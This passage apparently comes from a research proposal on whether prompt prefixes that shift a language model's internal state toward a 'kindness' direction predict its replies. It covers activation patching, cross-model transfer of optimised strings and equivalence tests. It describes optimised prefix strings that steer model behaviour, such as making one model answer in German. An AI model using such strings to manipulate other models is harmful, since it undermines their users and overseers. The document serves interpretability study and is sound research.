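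Correcting only the last token of the prompt probably won't be enough. Chen replaced the states of all the ordinary prompt tokens in a late layer with those from a run without the prefix. This removed 74 to 82 percent of the prefix's effect on the answer scores in three models. Replacing only the last token's state removed 5 percent in Qwen3.6, 43 percent in Qwen3-8B and 1 percent in Gemma. Researchers should therefore correct every token after the prefix, including those in the reply. For reply tokens, they can take h₀ from a run in which the model reads the same reply without the prefix.

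### New tasks and models

The 36,000 replies would come from one model and one set of prompts. Another team should write a second set and withhold it until the analysis is complete, to test whether the link holds on new tasks. This set should include longer tasks that use tools, where the prefix appears once and the model then takes many actions.

Results on one model may not carry over to another. A string that Akar optimised on Qwen3-1.7B made Qwen2.5-1.5B answer in German on 95 percent of prompts, while a string optimised on Gemma-2-2B worked on only 5 percent of prompts with Gemma-2-9B. Researchers can count a failure like the one on Gemma-2-9B as evidence against the link only if they also measure the shift in the new model, because if the link holds, a string that hardly shifts the model's state should hardly change its behaviour.

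Comparing models can also help show whether the shift predicts behaviour beyond what the text alone predicts. A reader who sees only the prefix would make the same guess for every model, even though the shift differs between models. Suppose one prefix causes a large shift in model A and a small one in model B, and another prefix does the opposite. If behaviour follows the shifts in both models, the text alone can't explain it. Researchers would need a separate kindness direction for each model, and should compare prefixes within each model, since some models respond more strongly to every prompt.

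Pinto counts each model as one observation when generalising across models, which is a demanding standard. If researchers find the link in all five models they test, the share of similar models with the link could still be as low as 55 percent, because at that share the chance of five successes out of five is about 5 percent (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). If they find it in ten out of ten models, the share could still be as low as 74 percent.

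### Results that would count against the link

A correlation that isn't significant doesn't show that there is no link. Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out every correlation large enough to matter. If the smallest correlation of interest is 0.3, they test the hypothesis that the true correlation is 0.3 or higher, and the hypothesis that it is −0.3 or lower. If they can reject both at the 5 percent level, they conclude that the true correlation is between −0.3 and 0.3. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within that range.

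Suppose the observed correlation is 0.05. With 20 prefixes, the interval runs from −0.34 to 0.42, which is too wide to show whether there is a link. With 120 prefixes, it runs from −0.10 to 0.20, which is good evidence against a link of the chosen size. If the true correlation is zero, about 93 prefixes give an 80 percent chance of passing the equivalence test, so 120 per family is enough for that test too.

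These results would count against the link or limit what people can claim about it:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3 in all three families | The shift has no useful correlation with behaviour |
| The link holds for instructions but not for optimised strings | Searching for high scores makes the score unreliable |
| Shuffled strings with low scores make replies just as kind | The words explain the effect better than the shift |
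| Strings aimed at other directions make replies just as kind | The choice of direction doesn't explain the effect |
| The shift adds nothing to the reader's guess | Developers can read the prefix instead |
| Replies stay just as kind after researchers move the state back | The prefix works by another route |

"Just as kind" and "adds nothing" each need an equivalence test of their own, with limits that the researchers set before seeing the replies.
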